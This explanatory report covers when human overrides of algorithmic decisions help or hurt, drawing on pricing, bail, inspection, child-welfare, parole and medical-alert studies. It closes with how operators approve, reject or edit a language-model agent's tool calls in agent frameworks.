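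Zalando first tested the overrides it expected to be worst, to limit the cost of the experiment. For each override, software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's own price. Huelden and colleagues took the half in which the manager's price compared worse, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. They blocked the overrides on a random selection of these products and left the rest to the usual process. They kept similar products in the same group, because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a similar pair instead. If only one pair's override had been blocked, the lost sale would have counted as a gain in the comparison group. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, which ran for 15 days.

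Blocking these overrides raised prices by roughly a third. Revenue fell by 60%, but profit was 237% higher than it would have been with the overrides.

The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range, with about five million combinations of product and country. For 13 days, the company blocked every override in the treatment group, regardless of how the software rated it.

| Overrides blocked | Items sold | Revenue | Profit |
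|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse-rated half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: worse-rated half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better-rated half | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment: all overridden products | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: whole range, including products nobody overrode | −6% | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

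Blocking the better-rated overrides cut profit on those products by about a third, so those overrides had been making the company money. Across all overridden products, blocking cut profit by an estimated 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 29% loss to a 4% gain. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a sizeable benefit from keeping overrides, so the experiment doesn't show that they make no difference on average.

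### What the 237% means

The percentage comes from this formula:

*relative effect = (profit with overrides blocked − profit with overrides allowed) / |profit with overrides allowed|*

The vertical bars remove any minus sign. An effect of +237% could therefore describe a group of products that loses 100 euros with overrides and earns 137 without them, or one that earns 100 euros with overrides and 337 without them. When profit with overrides is close to zero, even a small gain produces a large percentage. Zalando did not publish the amounts in euros.

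The problem appears in the first experiment, where Huelden and colleagues split the products into two groups by the rating of their overrides. The better-rated overrides did less damage, since blocking them gained about 42 euros for every 100 gained by blocking the worst-rated ones. Yet blocking raised profit by 477% in the better-rated group and by only 144% in the other. The percentage was larger because the better-rated group's profit with overrides was much closer to zero, about 9 euros from it on the same scale, compared with 69 for the other group. One group was also making a profit while the other was making a loss.

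The two experiments also produced very different results. The worse-rated half of the overrides in the second experiment was meant to be the same sort as all those in the first, but blocking them raised profit by only 11%, compared with 237% in the first, and even the 11% could be chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way, so sample size can't explain the gap between the two results. Part of the explanation may be that managers had discounted less deeply in the second experiment, where blocking raised prices by only about 14%. The baseline profit may also have been further from zero. The first experiment is good evidence that those overrides lost money, but its percentage shouldn't be applied to other overrides.

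Both experiments were also short for a business that sells seasonal clothes. Managers often discount to clear excess stock. When Zalando blocked those discounts, many items stayed in the warehouse, and a 15-day window is too short to show what they eventually earned or cost. Short trials may also miss the effect of overrides on later training.

Three of the study's four authors worked at Zalando. The study came out as a discussion paper in March 2024 and appears to have no journal version yet.

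### Why software could rate the overrides

It is surprising that the ratings worked at all, because the software rated each override using its own forecast, which did not include what the manager knew about fashion trends. If good overrides came only from private information, they would have been hard to identify using that forecast.

Huelden and colleagues believe that the optimiser's limits explain this. Suppose the forecast favours a 40% discount, but a rule against sudden changes, meant to guard against forecast errors, stops the optimiser at 20%. If a manager independently chooses 40% too, going past the limit is probably safe because two separate judgements agree. On this account, some of the best overrides are those in which the manager agrees with the model's forecast. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

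The rating also depends on keeping the forecast read-only, because a manager who could raise the sales forecast for a 40% discount could also raise the override's score by doing so.

### Merchants and restaurant inspectors

A field experiment at a car-parts retailer found a similar mixture of good and bad overrides. Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) that merchants significantly reduced profit when they overrode the company's software. The paper describes the software as making the decisions, so it seems closer to Zalando's algorithm than to an adviser.

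The merchants did beat the software on products whose sales were still growing, but they did worse on mature and declining products. This is probably because a growing product has a short sales history, which gives the software little to learn from, while a merchant may know why demand is rising. The merchant has less to add once there are years of data.

This overall loss contrasts with the gain of almost 5% when merchants at a chain of spare-parts shops edited forecasts. It would take an experiment with both controls on the same products to establish whether merchants should correct forecasts and leave decisions alone.

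Inspectors in one city achieved even less with their discretion. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues) evaluates a pilot in which an inspections department gave its staff lists of restaurants to visit. Some restaurants were on the lists because inspectors had ranked them highly. Others were chosen by a simple algorithm that averaged past violations, or by a more complex one that also used data from the review site Yelp. All the lists were recommendations.

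Restaurants picked by the algorithms had over 50% more violations than those picked by inspectors, and the simple average did nearly as well as the complex model. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit those restaurants as the ones they picked themselves, which eliminated much of the benefit.

The inspectors seem to have rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own ideas about which restaurants break the rules. Glaeser and colleagues checked for good reasons, such as saving travel time or catching up on overdue inspections, and for a focus on serious violations or popular restaurants, but found little sign of any of them. Distrust of algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, because the department hadn't told inspectors that an algorithm was involved.

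This study is also missing some outcomes, because inspectors can count violations only at the restaurants they visit. If inspectors followed the algorithms only when a restaurant looked especially bad, the 50% figure would be too high. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that this could explain the whole gap, though their paper is a preliminary draft. They also interviewed 29 inspection departments. A few had tried algorithms but none had kept them, and all the departments gave inspectors considerable discretion.

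### Comparing judges at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues relied on how the city assigned cases, which gave judges a similar mix of defendants, because a court can't randomly block a judge's decision to detain someone it considers dangerous.

Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm could also release 70% by choosing the defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of these people, so their outcomes are missing, but other judges released more of the group. If judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct in 14% of those releases, and judges who release 90% see 15%, extending the trend in a straight line gives an estimate of 16% for releasing the whole group. The algorithm's misconduct rate would then be two percentage points lower than the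 judge's at the same release rate.

Holding the release rate constant separates a judge's skill from her caution. If a judge detains nearly everyone, few of the defendants she releases will get into trouble, but that doesn't show she can tell who is dangerous. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people, and still follows its ranking of who is riskiest, will score the same as the algorithm.

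On average, judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges could have achieved less misconduct by choosing their overrides at random.

The method assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. That is more reasonable for bail than for sentencing, because the law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) looked only at missed court dates, only at new crimes or only at violent crimes, so the weaker judges weren't just concentrating on one of these. Different ways of extending the line to the missing outcomes gave similar results too.

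Because the algorithm only advised these judges, the study doesn't show how well they would supervise a system that released people by default.

### When the score is wrong by accident

The Allegheny County hotline provides the best evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes. A call worker hears an allegation of neglect or abuse and decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, software gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If it predicted a particularly high risk that a child would be removed from home, it flagged the call, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

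Workers did respond to the system. After its introduction, they sent 77% of the highest-risk calls for investigation, up from 65%, and 49% of other calls, down from 61%.

The county later found that some scores had been wrong, mainly because database queries had returned zeros instead of real values. In their first study of the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) concluded that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues then examined 10,946 calls in more detail by comparing calls that should have had the same score.

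When the displayed score was too low, the odds that workers would ask for an investigation were about 70% higher than for a correctly scored call with the same true score. That would raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%. A missing flag partly offset this increase. The extra investigations appear to have been justified, because they were more likely to end with the county offering the family services or reopening an earlier case.

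Workers were less reliable when the system exaggerated the risk. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and these investigations were much less likely to lead to services, though neither estimate met the study's standard for statistical significance. Requiring a supervisor's approval may have contributed, because it made closing a flagged call harder than investigating it.

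The fault wasn't random, as Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge. An erroneous zero lowers a family's score only if the family has something on record, so the calls that were scored too low may have differed from the others in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Workers could also look up the family's records themselves, and someone who sees three earlier cases in the file has good reason to distrust a low score. An operator who sees only the system's output would be much less likely to catch the same fault.

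People don't always correct errors in both directions. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study of mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low.

### Stricter supervision in Georgia

Overrides seem to have improved results in Assamidanov and Powell's parole study. Georgia's algorithm scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends one of three levels of supervision, which the officer can change. Parolees whose officers chose a stricter level were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than those whose officers followed the recommendation. Choosing a more lenient level made no significant difference.

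The study describes parolees as randomly assigned to officers, but its evidence is weaker than that suggests because its estimates don't use the random assignment. Instead, they compare parolees who had an override with those who didn't, adjusting for recorded differences. The results could therefore reflect which parolees officers chose to override rather than the effect of the override.

In Assamidanov and Powell's study, the people under stricter supervision had more arrests for violence, but they were older on average and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crime and drugs. Many of them may have been less likely to be arrested again in any case. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimated benefit from 8.0 percentage points to 6.0. These results partly contradict Assamidanov and Powell's argument that the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate because officers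 pick riskier people for stricter supervision.

Even if the stricter supervision did prevent crime, it might have worked just as well for people the algorithm chose. Testing the officers' judgement would require giving both groups the same amount of extra supervision.

The Georgia study's result is compatible with the finding that overrides in federal probation made risk levels worse at predicting arrests, because the two studies measured different things. When closer supervision prevents an arrest, the outcome counts as a success in the Georgia study but as a wrong prediction in the federal one.

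### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

Private information helps only if people know which of it matters. In the bail study, good and bad judges used the facts in the algorithm's data in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated judges' release decisions using only the data available to the first. The extra information helped the good judges, who did better than their imitations, but the bad judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions without it.

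In a survey, the good judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and the bad judges to demographic factors such as race. People who always average their own view with the algorithm's make a related mistake.

It is hard to tell from a CV who will override well. The good and bad judges had similar years of experience and similar politics, and the one notable difference was that the bad judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. An organisation therefore has to measure the results of people's overrides to know whose to trust.

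Incentives can push even a skilled person towards the wrong action. When a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out if a detained defendant would have behaved well. The economist Alex Albright found that judges made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more often in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for decisions the algorithm had recommended.

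After the weaker judges in the other study heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. Fear of a visible mistake may also explain this drop. Misconduct among the people they did release did not detectably fall.

The number of products and countries limits how much a manager's private information can improve prices. The average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products. A manager may know a lot about a few of them but can't work out the right price for each one in every country. In practice, Zalando's managers propose the same discount everywhere, so a manager who correctly sees that a boot has gone out of fashion in Germany may also set a bad price for it in Spain. When the experiments blocked managers' overrides, prices varied more between countries.

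Operators can also prevent failures that these studies were unlikely to capture. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that unsupervised pricing software listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A two-week experiment that measures average profit will probably not include such an error. A manager whose routine discounts lose a little money could still be worth employing if they notice the penny prices in time.

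## How much freedom should an override give, and how hard should it be to use?

A company that lets managers override its pricing software wants them to correct errors like the $23 million textbook without cutting thousands of sensible prices. It can limit what an override may do or make overriding harder. But it also needs its staff to accept the software, and experiments suggest that people rely on an imperfect model more readily if they can change its answers, even slightly.

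### Three experiments on adjustable forecasts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how real American high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, estimated a percentile (the percentage of students who scored lower), and earned a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

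The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and the second had 816 online. Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model's forecasts or only their own. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

| Study | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% |
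| First | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| First | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Second | None | 47% |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

The size of the limit made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. On average, people changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

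In both studies, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate than those who couldn't. This was because more of them used the model, which beat most people's unaided guesses.

In the third study, all 818 online participants had to use the model. For the first ten forecasts, some had to accept its answers unchanged, some could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. People who couldn't change anything made significantly smaller errors than those who could change the answers freely. The errors of the group with a limit fell in between, but they were not significantly larger than the unchanged model's.

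Participants then learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Average errors were 17.9 percentiles for people who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgment. These differences partly reflect who chose each method. However, the researchers randomly assigned whether people were offered limited or unlimited adjustment, and the groups offered limited adjustment did better.

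Being able to adjust the model also seemed to improve people's opinion of it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. But those who hadn't been able to adjust it had also made no forecasts in the first round, so they hadn't seen how large their own errors would be.

The benefit of adjustment therefore depends on what people would do without it. If they would otherwise ignore the model, the company gains more from getting them to use it than it loses from their changes. A system that acts by default doesn't need each operator's consent, so the company gains less this way. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees who have to follow an algorithm exactly may become dissatisfied or push for a change, which could eventually matter for default systems too.

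### Do the results hold up?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a different task, asking 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The share of participants who chose the model rose from 51.1% when they had to take its forecasts unchanged to 73.9% when they could change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

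Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The graphs made little difference to whether participants chose the model (63.9% with the graphs and 60.2% without), and less difference than a small amount of control did. The graphs may have a small effect on accuracy, but confirming an effect of the size observed would take about 1,300 participants.

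People's average error was 128 bicycles when they couldn't adjust the model, 110 when they could adjust it within limits and 100 when they could adjust it freely. The model's average error was about 80, so adjustment again helped mainly by getting people to use the model.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a smaller effect with the student-ranking task. Its 292 participants chose between estimates from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Even when participants couldn't change the estimates, they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. The alternative was another person's judgement rather than their own, which may explain why so few participants avoided the algorithm.

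People are not always reluctant to use algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans. Where reluctance exists, remedies tend to have modest effects. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on many kinds of remedy and found an average effect size of 0.23, which researchers usually call small.

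### Control over the output or over the training

Operators might also accept a model because they helped to build it. In a 2023 paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova compared "outcome control", which let people decide how to use the model's predictions, with "process control", which let them choose the algorithm that trained the model or the facts it used as inputs.

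Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the inputs did not. People who had both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

This is encouraging for designs that keep the model read-only. If an override makes operators willing to use a system, letting them change its training too may not make them any more willing, and each change would affect every later case. There may still be other reasons to involve them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting forecasters choose the model and its parameters increased their satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. It also notes that people often avoid the worst model even when they don't pick the best.

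Cheng and Chouldechova's replication only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and an earlier workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), discusses how hard it is to replicate such studies with online workers. Bohlen and colleagues replicated the effect more clearly, so it is probably real, but its size could be quite different among professionals who use the same system every day.

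### A small change to a forecast can be a large change to a price

Participants in all these experiments changed predictions, and no policy then turned the changed predictions into actions. Applying the results to action overrides is therefore an inference. This is reasonable if people mainly want some influence over the result, but a limit that suits a forecast may not suit an action.

In the coat shop, lowering the full-price forecast from 10 coats to 9.5 is enough to make the policy cut the price by 20 euros, so even a strict limit on forecast edits would do little to restrain a manager who wanted the discount.

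A strict limit on price changes could be too restrictive. If the manager may change a price by only 10%, the 80-euro price is out of reach. A participant allowed to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles could always make it slightly better, but a manager allowed to adjust a price by 10 euros may have no worthwhile option. Operators may therefore be less happy with a tiny range of actions than participants were with a tiny range of forecasts.

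### Limiting the size or number of overrides

A limit on the size of an override prevents an operator from turning a good proposal into a very bad action, but it is most harmful when the system has made its biggest mistakes, because the operator can't fix them. If managers can change a price by at most 10%, the $23 million textbook will still cost at least $20.7 million.

An absolute range avoids this problem. The shop could forbid textbook prices outside 5 to 500 dollars, whoever sets them, and let managers choose any price within that range. Alternatively, it could keep the 10% limit for routine changes and allow larger ones with a second person's approval.

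The shop could also limit the number of overrides. In an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount changed 8.5 on average, and 39% changed all 10. Their changes averaged 5.3 percentiles across all 20 forecasts, compared with 4.7 for people who could change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The two groups were about equally accurate.

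Rationing overrides suits an operator who has important private information about a few cases, because it allows large changes where they are needed. It works badly when one event affects many cases at once. For example, a manager with ten overrides a week can't change the prices of 30 coats in response to a rival's sale.

The evidence favours small changes in some settings but not others. In the test-score experiments, the model had all the information that participants had, so large departures from its predictions were rarely justified. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit may not help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. This may explain why large adjustments did better than small ones in Fildes and colleagues' company data.

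### Letting operators move only one way

Allowing overrides in only one direction makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Spain's police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers answer questions, the software calculates a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the police provide. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), an official guide from the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, describes the assessment as an aid to the professional's decision.

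*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers could raise the software's risk level but not lower it, and that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. Spain has since adopted a new protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), so officers' powers may have changed.

One court case shows what an upward-only rule is meant to prevent. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low. The officers made no further enquiries and recorded her risk as "not appreciated", a level below low. In September 2020, Spain's National Court held the interior ministry liable for the inadequate protection she received. If the software had blocked reductions, her rating would have stayed at low, which might still have been too low.

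Under an upward-only rule, officers can't correct levels that the software set too high. Suppose the software places 30 of 100 women at the high level, but ten of them should be lower and ten of the other 70 should be high. If officers find every mistake and can move cases both ways, 30 women end up at the high level. If officers can only raise levels, 40 do. With the same total police hours, each of those women then gets a quarter less time, including those in the most danger.

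Limits on the direction of overrides can also reflect which overrides have worked in the past, as with Cash Management Solutions' practice of reviewing only increases in cash orders. The right direction depends on the task. Allegheny County's call workers were better at catching risk scores that were too low than ones that were too high, so an upward-only rule would have suited their strengths.

### Asking for a reason

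Requiring operators to give a reason for each override should make them stop and think, and engineers can learn from the reasons what the model is missing. In the spare-parts data, changes with explanations also had better results, though not necessarily because of the explanations.

Hospitals have much more experience with this. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks the order against the patient's records and may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list. The usual roles are reversed, since the person proposes the action and the software checks it, but this is good evidence about how people respond when they are asked to give a reason for an override.

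*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors and other prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A single override rate for the whole hospital would not have shown that prescribers were usually right to override allergy warnings and usually wrong to override kidney warnings.

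The reasons prescribers select for overriding an alert aren't always true. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked 121 appropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended. According to the medical records, the prescriber had done so in only 43 cases (35.5%). An engineer who relied on the selected reasons would greatly overestimate how much monitoring patients received.

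A shorter list of reasons is quicker to use but makes people more likely to pick one that doesn't fit. The coat shop could offer "rival's price", "display or advertising", "excess stock" and "other", with a text box for "other". The shop can also use these categories to decide whether to correct the forecast or only the price. If "other" becomes the most common answer, the list needs changing. Someone also has to read the reasons, because operators will soon stop filling in the form carefully if nobody uses it.

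### Asking a second person

A second approver can catch typing errors and overrides that serve the operator's interests more than the organisation's. Requiring one takes two people's time and delays the action, and the federal probation results show that it doesn't guarantee good overrides.

Approval can also be too superficial to catch a bad override. A batch check like Zalando's may keep a country's discounts at a suitable level overall, but it won't catch a bad price for one boot. An approver needs enough time, some information the operator didn't have, and a way to see the model's original proposal.

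If only overrides need approval, managers also have a reason to accept the software's prices, even bad ones, because they have to persuade someone only when they correct a price. The shop can reduce this imbalance by also sending the approver a random sample of accepted prices, or by requiring approval only for overrides that are large, hard to reverse or unusual for that manager.

### Warnings about overrides that are likely to fail

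A warning can target only particular overrides. Zalando's experiments showed that software can identify some of the overrides most likely to lose money, but the company blocked those overrides and did not test whether a warning would have changed managers' minds.

Such a warning can be wrong because it relies on a forecast that lacks the manager's private information. During the rival's sale, the forecast would predict a loss of 20 euros from an override that actually gains 20. The shop could set a threshold so that a predicted loss of 20 euros triggers no warning, but a price of 60 euros, with a predicted loss of 280, does.

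The message should show the comparison and ask what the model may have missed. "Forecast profit falls from 500 to 220 euros" gives the manager something to check, unlike "Are you sure?" The hospital figures suggest that frequent warnings become less effective, even when they concern possible harm to a patient, which is more alarming than a smaller profit on a coat.

Making a warning almost impossible to dismiss changes behaviour, but it can also delay urgent treatment. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert…*) ran a randomised trial of an alert that nearly blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients had delays in treatment they needed immediately,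 and the researchers ended the trial early.

### Feedback on past overrides

Operators can improve only if they learn how their earlier overrides turned out. Someone who rejects an algorithm's advice may never discover that it was right. *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, a Neuroscience News report, describes research that attributes some apparent distrust of algorithms to this missing feedback.

Feedback on price overrides requires an estimate of what the proposed price would have earned. The result for a single coat would mostly reflect luck, so a report could cover a month of overrides. It could show that the manager's 40 overrides earned an estimated 300 euros less than the proposed prices would have, with a range of uncertainty, and list the products on which the manager did best.

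Dietvorst and colleagues found in earlier work that people often abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Feedback should therefore show the operator's errors next to the model's. In the third study on adjustable forecasts, over 80% of people in every group chose to keep using the model in some way after learning how they had done.

The effect of feedback also depends on who else sees it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which a worker's choice to follow or override an algorithm signals something about their ability. In the model, less skilled workers would do better to follow the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. If bosses see frequent overrides as a sign of expertise, publicly ranking workers could encourage the less skilled ones to override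 more.

### A right to override that people can't use

An organisation can give operators full permission to override and still leave them with little real choice. Suppose the coat manager reviews 100 prices a week, disagrees with 20, and has a target of accepting 95. To meet the target, the manager must leave 15 prices that seem wrong. The shop's records will show 95% acceptance, and the next person to evaluate the software may take that as proof that managers agree with it.

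Paperwork can have the same effect without any target. If each override takes ten minutes to explain, 20 of them take more than three hours. A correction that earns the shop 20 euros is probably worth ten minutes of a manager's time, but the manager doesn't receive the 20 euros and may have other work to finish. Extra effort removes the overrides that operators care least about, which are not necessarily the worst ones, because a manager who is confident but wrong will still fill in the form.

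In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, chiefly over its use of competing landlords' private data. Their complaint also alleged that RealPage made its recommendations easier to accept than to reject. Landlords could have the software accept recommendations automatically, but a property manager who wanted a different rent had to justify it and might have to deal with one of RealPage's pricing advisers.

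RealPage answered that its customers were always free to reject recommendations, that it never punished them for doing so, and that acceptance rates varied widely. All of this could be true even if the procedure discouraged people from rejecting recommendations. Settling the matter would require knowing how often managers wanted a different rent but gave up, which can't be determined from acceptance rates.

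In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement restricted the company's use of private data and required it to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned rents between competitors. Because the company settled, no trial tested the allegations about overrides.

### An override that takes no thought

Making overrides effortless creates other problems. A manager who can discount a whole category by 40% with one click can make thousands of mistakes as easily as one. It's also easy to change a number slightly just to feel involved, as many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have done when they moved forecasts by a percentile or two.

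People with complete freedom don't necessarily intervene where it matters, either. Sele and Chugunova let some participants adjust every estimate without restriction. These participants were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors than estimates with smaller errors, and they tended to make smaller changes when they did. They received no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to learn which estimates to distrust.

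In other settings, people intervene too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the US public and people at the West Point military academy on identifying aircraft with advice from an algorithm. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Making overrides harder would have reduced how often they rejected correct advice, but they would also have accepted more incorrect advice.

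Designers could ask operators to record their own answer before showing them the system's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases and gave them AI support either before or after they recorded their own view. Incorrect support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. But early advice from a good model also has benefits. In the first Dietvorst study, people who saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own avoided very large errors. Answering first is also slow, so it suits a parole decision better than a list of 1,000 coat prices.

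When time is short, the operator can act first and explain the override afterward. A technician should be able to close a valve with one movement and give the reason once the plant is safe. The coat manager has time to give a reason first, at least when the new price won't appear until morning. But if the shop's website is selling coats for a penny, the manager needs to be able to change the price at once and fill in the form later.

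## How do overrides work when the system is a language-model agent using tools?

An AI agent's language model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a database query or sending an email. As in the coat shop, an operator can override these actions before they take effect. But the agent chooses its next action by reading a record of the earlier ones, so an override can influence the rest of the task. Agents can also ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

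### What a tool call is

Suppose the coat shop's manager asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them from the database. A developer has given the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model reads this list along with the conversation so far, and writes a structured request known as a tool call:

```
tool:   execute_sql
input:  DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01'
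```

The model can't run the query itself. The surrounding software reads the request, runs the query and adds the result, such as "Deleted 42 rows", to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and writes another tool call or a final answer.

The tool call is the proposed action, and the policy is the model that turns the conversation into a call. The system usually has no separate prediction for an operator to correct. The model may write out a plan first, but the plan is just more text in the conversation.

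### Approving, rejecting and editing a call

The software runs the tools, so it can wait for a person before running one. *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to LangChain, a widely known framework for building agents, describes a component that checks each tool call against the developer's settings. If a call needs review, the component saves the state of the task and pauses. The operator can approve the call, reject it with an explanation, or edit its inputs. The operator can also answer in the tool's place, an option meant for tools that put a question to the user. LangChain warns against using this option to refuse an action, because the model receives the answer as a successful result.

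Of these, only editing replaces one action with another. In the mode that LangChain recommends for new agents, the operator can change a call's inputs but not the tool. The manager could correct the date in the deletion query, but to use a backup tool instead, they would have to reject the call, explain why and wait for the agent to propose a new one.

Developers choose which responses an operator can give to each tool call. In one of LangChain's examples, the agent reads data without review. The operator can edit a file before the agent saves it, but can only approve or reject a database query. Developers can also require review only under certain conditions, such as when a query does more than read data. The software checks the condition again after the operator answers. If the call no longer meets the condition, which could happen if the condition depends on the time of day, the software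 ignores the answer and runs the tool, even if the operator rejected the call.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a similar framework, described in *Handle approvals and user input*. The software pauses and calls a function written by the developer, which can show the requested tool call to the user. The function then allows the tool call, with its original input or a changed one, or denies it with a message that the model reads. The user can also approve a tool call and save a rule that lets matching calls skip the prompt in future.

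Users are not asked about every tool call. Anthropic's software first checks the rules that deny calls, then the general permission mode, then the rules that allow calls, and asks the user only about the calls that remain. A developer can add a separate check that also covers calls an earlier rule has allowed. Without that check, a missing prompt may mean only that a rule approved the call.

### The override becomes part of the conversation

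An override leaves the model's weights unchanged. But if *h* is the conversation so far and *π* is the policy, then:

*proposed call = π(h)*

*new h = old h + record of the call + result of the executed call*

The override changes *h* but not the function *π*. In the coat shop, a price of 80 euros affected the next proposal only indirectly, for example through the number of coats left. With an agent, the software writes the consequences of the override directly into the policy's input, and that input can include instructions. If the manager rejects a tool call and explains that the file belongs in the archive folder, the agent may put later files there too.

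The manager's explanation can have much the same effect as a policy edit for the rest of the conversation, but it isn't strictly one, because a new conversation starts without it. A manager who wants to correct only one file should write "this file only".

Some agents also save notes to a memory that they read in later conversations. If the agent saves a note that the manager wants files in the archive folder, the correction will affect future tasks, even if the weights are read-only. The operator therefore also needs to be able to see and delete the notes, and the override log should record any note that came from an override. A saved permission rule is different, because the software can enforce it without the model reading it.

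### Telling the agent about an edit

Suppose the agent asks to save the old orders in `orders_archive.csv`, and the manager changes the destination to `archive/orders_2024.csv`. The software can record the edit in three ways.

| Record in the conversation | What the model reads next |
|---|---|
| The original call, without explanation | A request for one file and a result that names another |
| The original call and a note about the edit | The request, the manager's replacement and its result |
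| The edited call, as if the agent had written it | A request and a result that match |

In May 2026, Anthropic's guide stated that Claude would see the result of an edited call but not be told about the edit. Its example replaced the folder `/tmp` with `/tmp/sandbox` in every shell command. The replacement didn't apply to the file-reading tool, so an agent that saved a file with a shell command and then tried to open it with that tool would look in the wrong folder. With no explanation, the model may treat the missing file as a fault and save it again.

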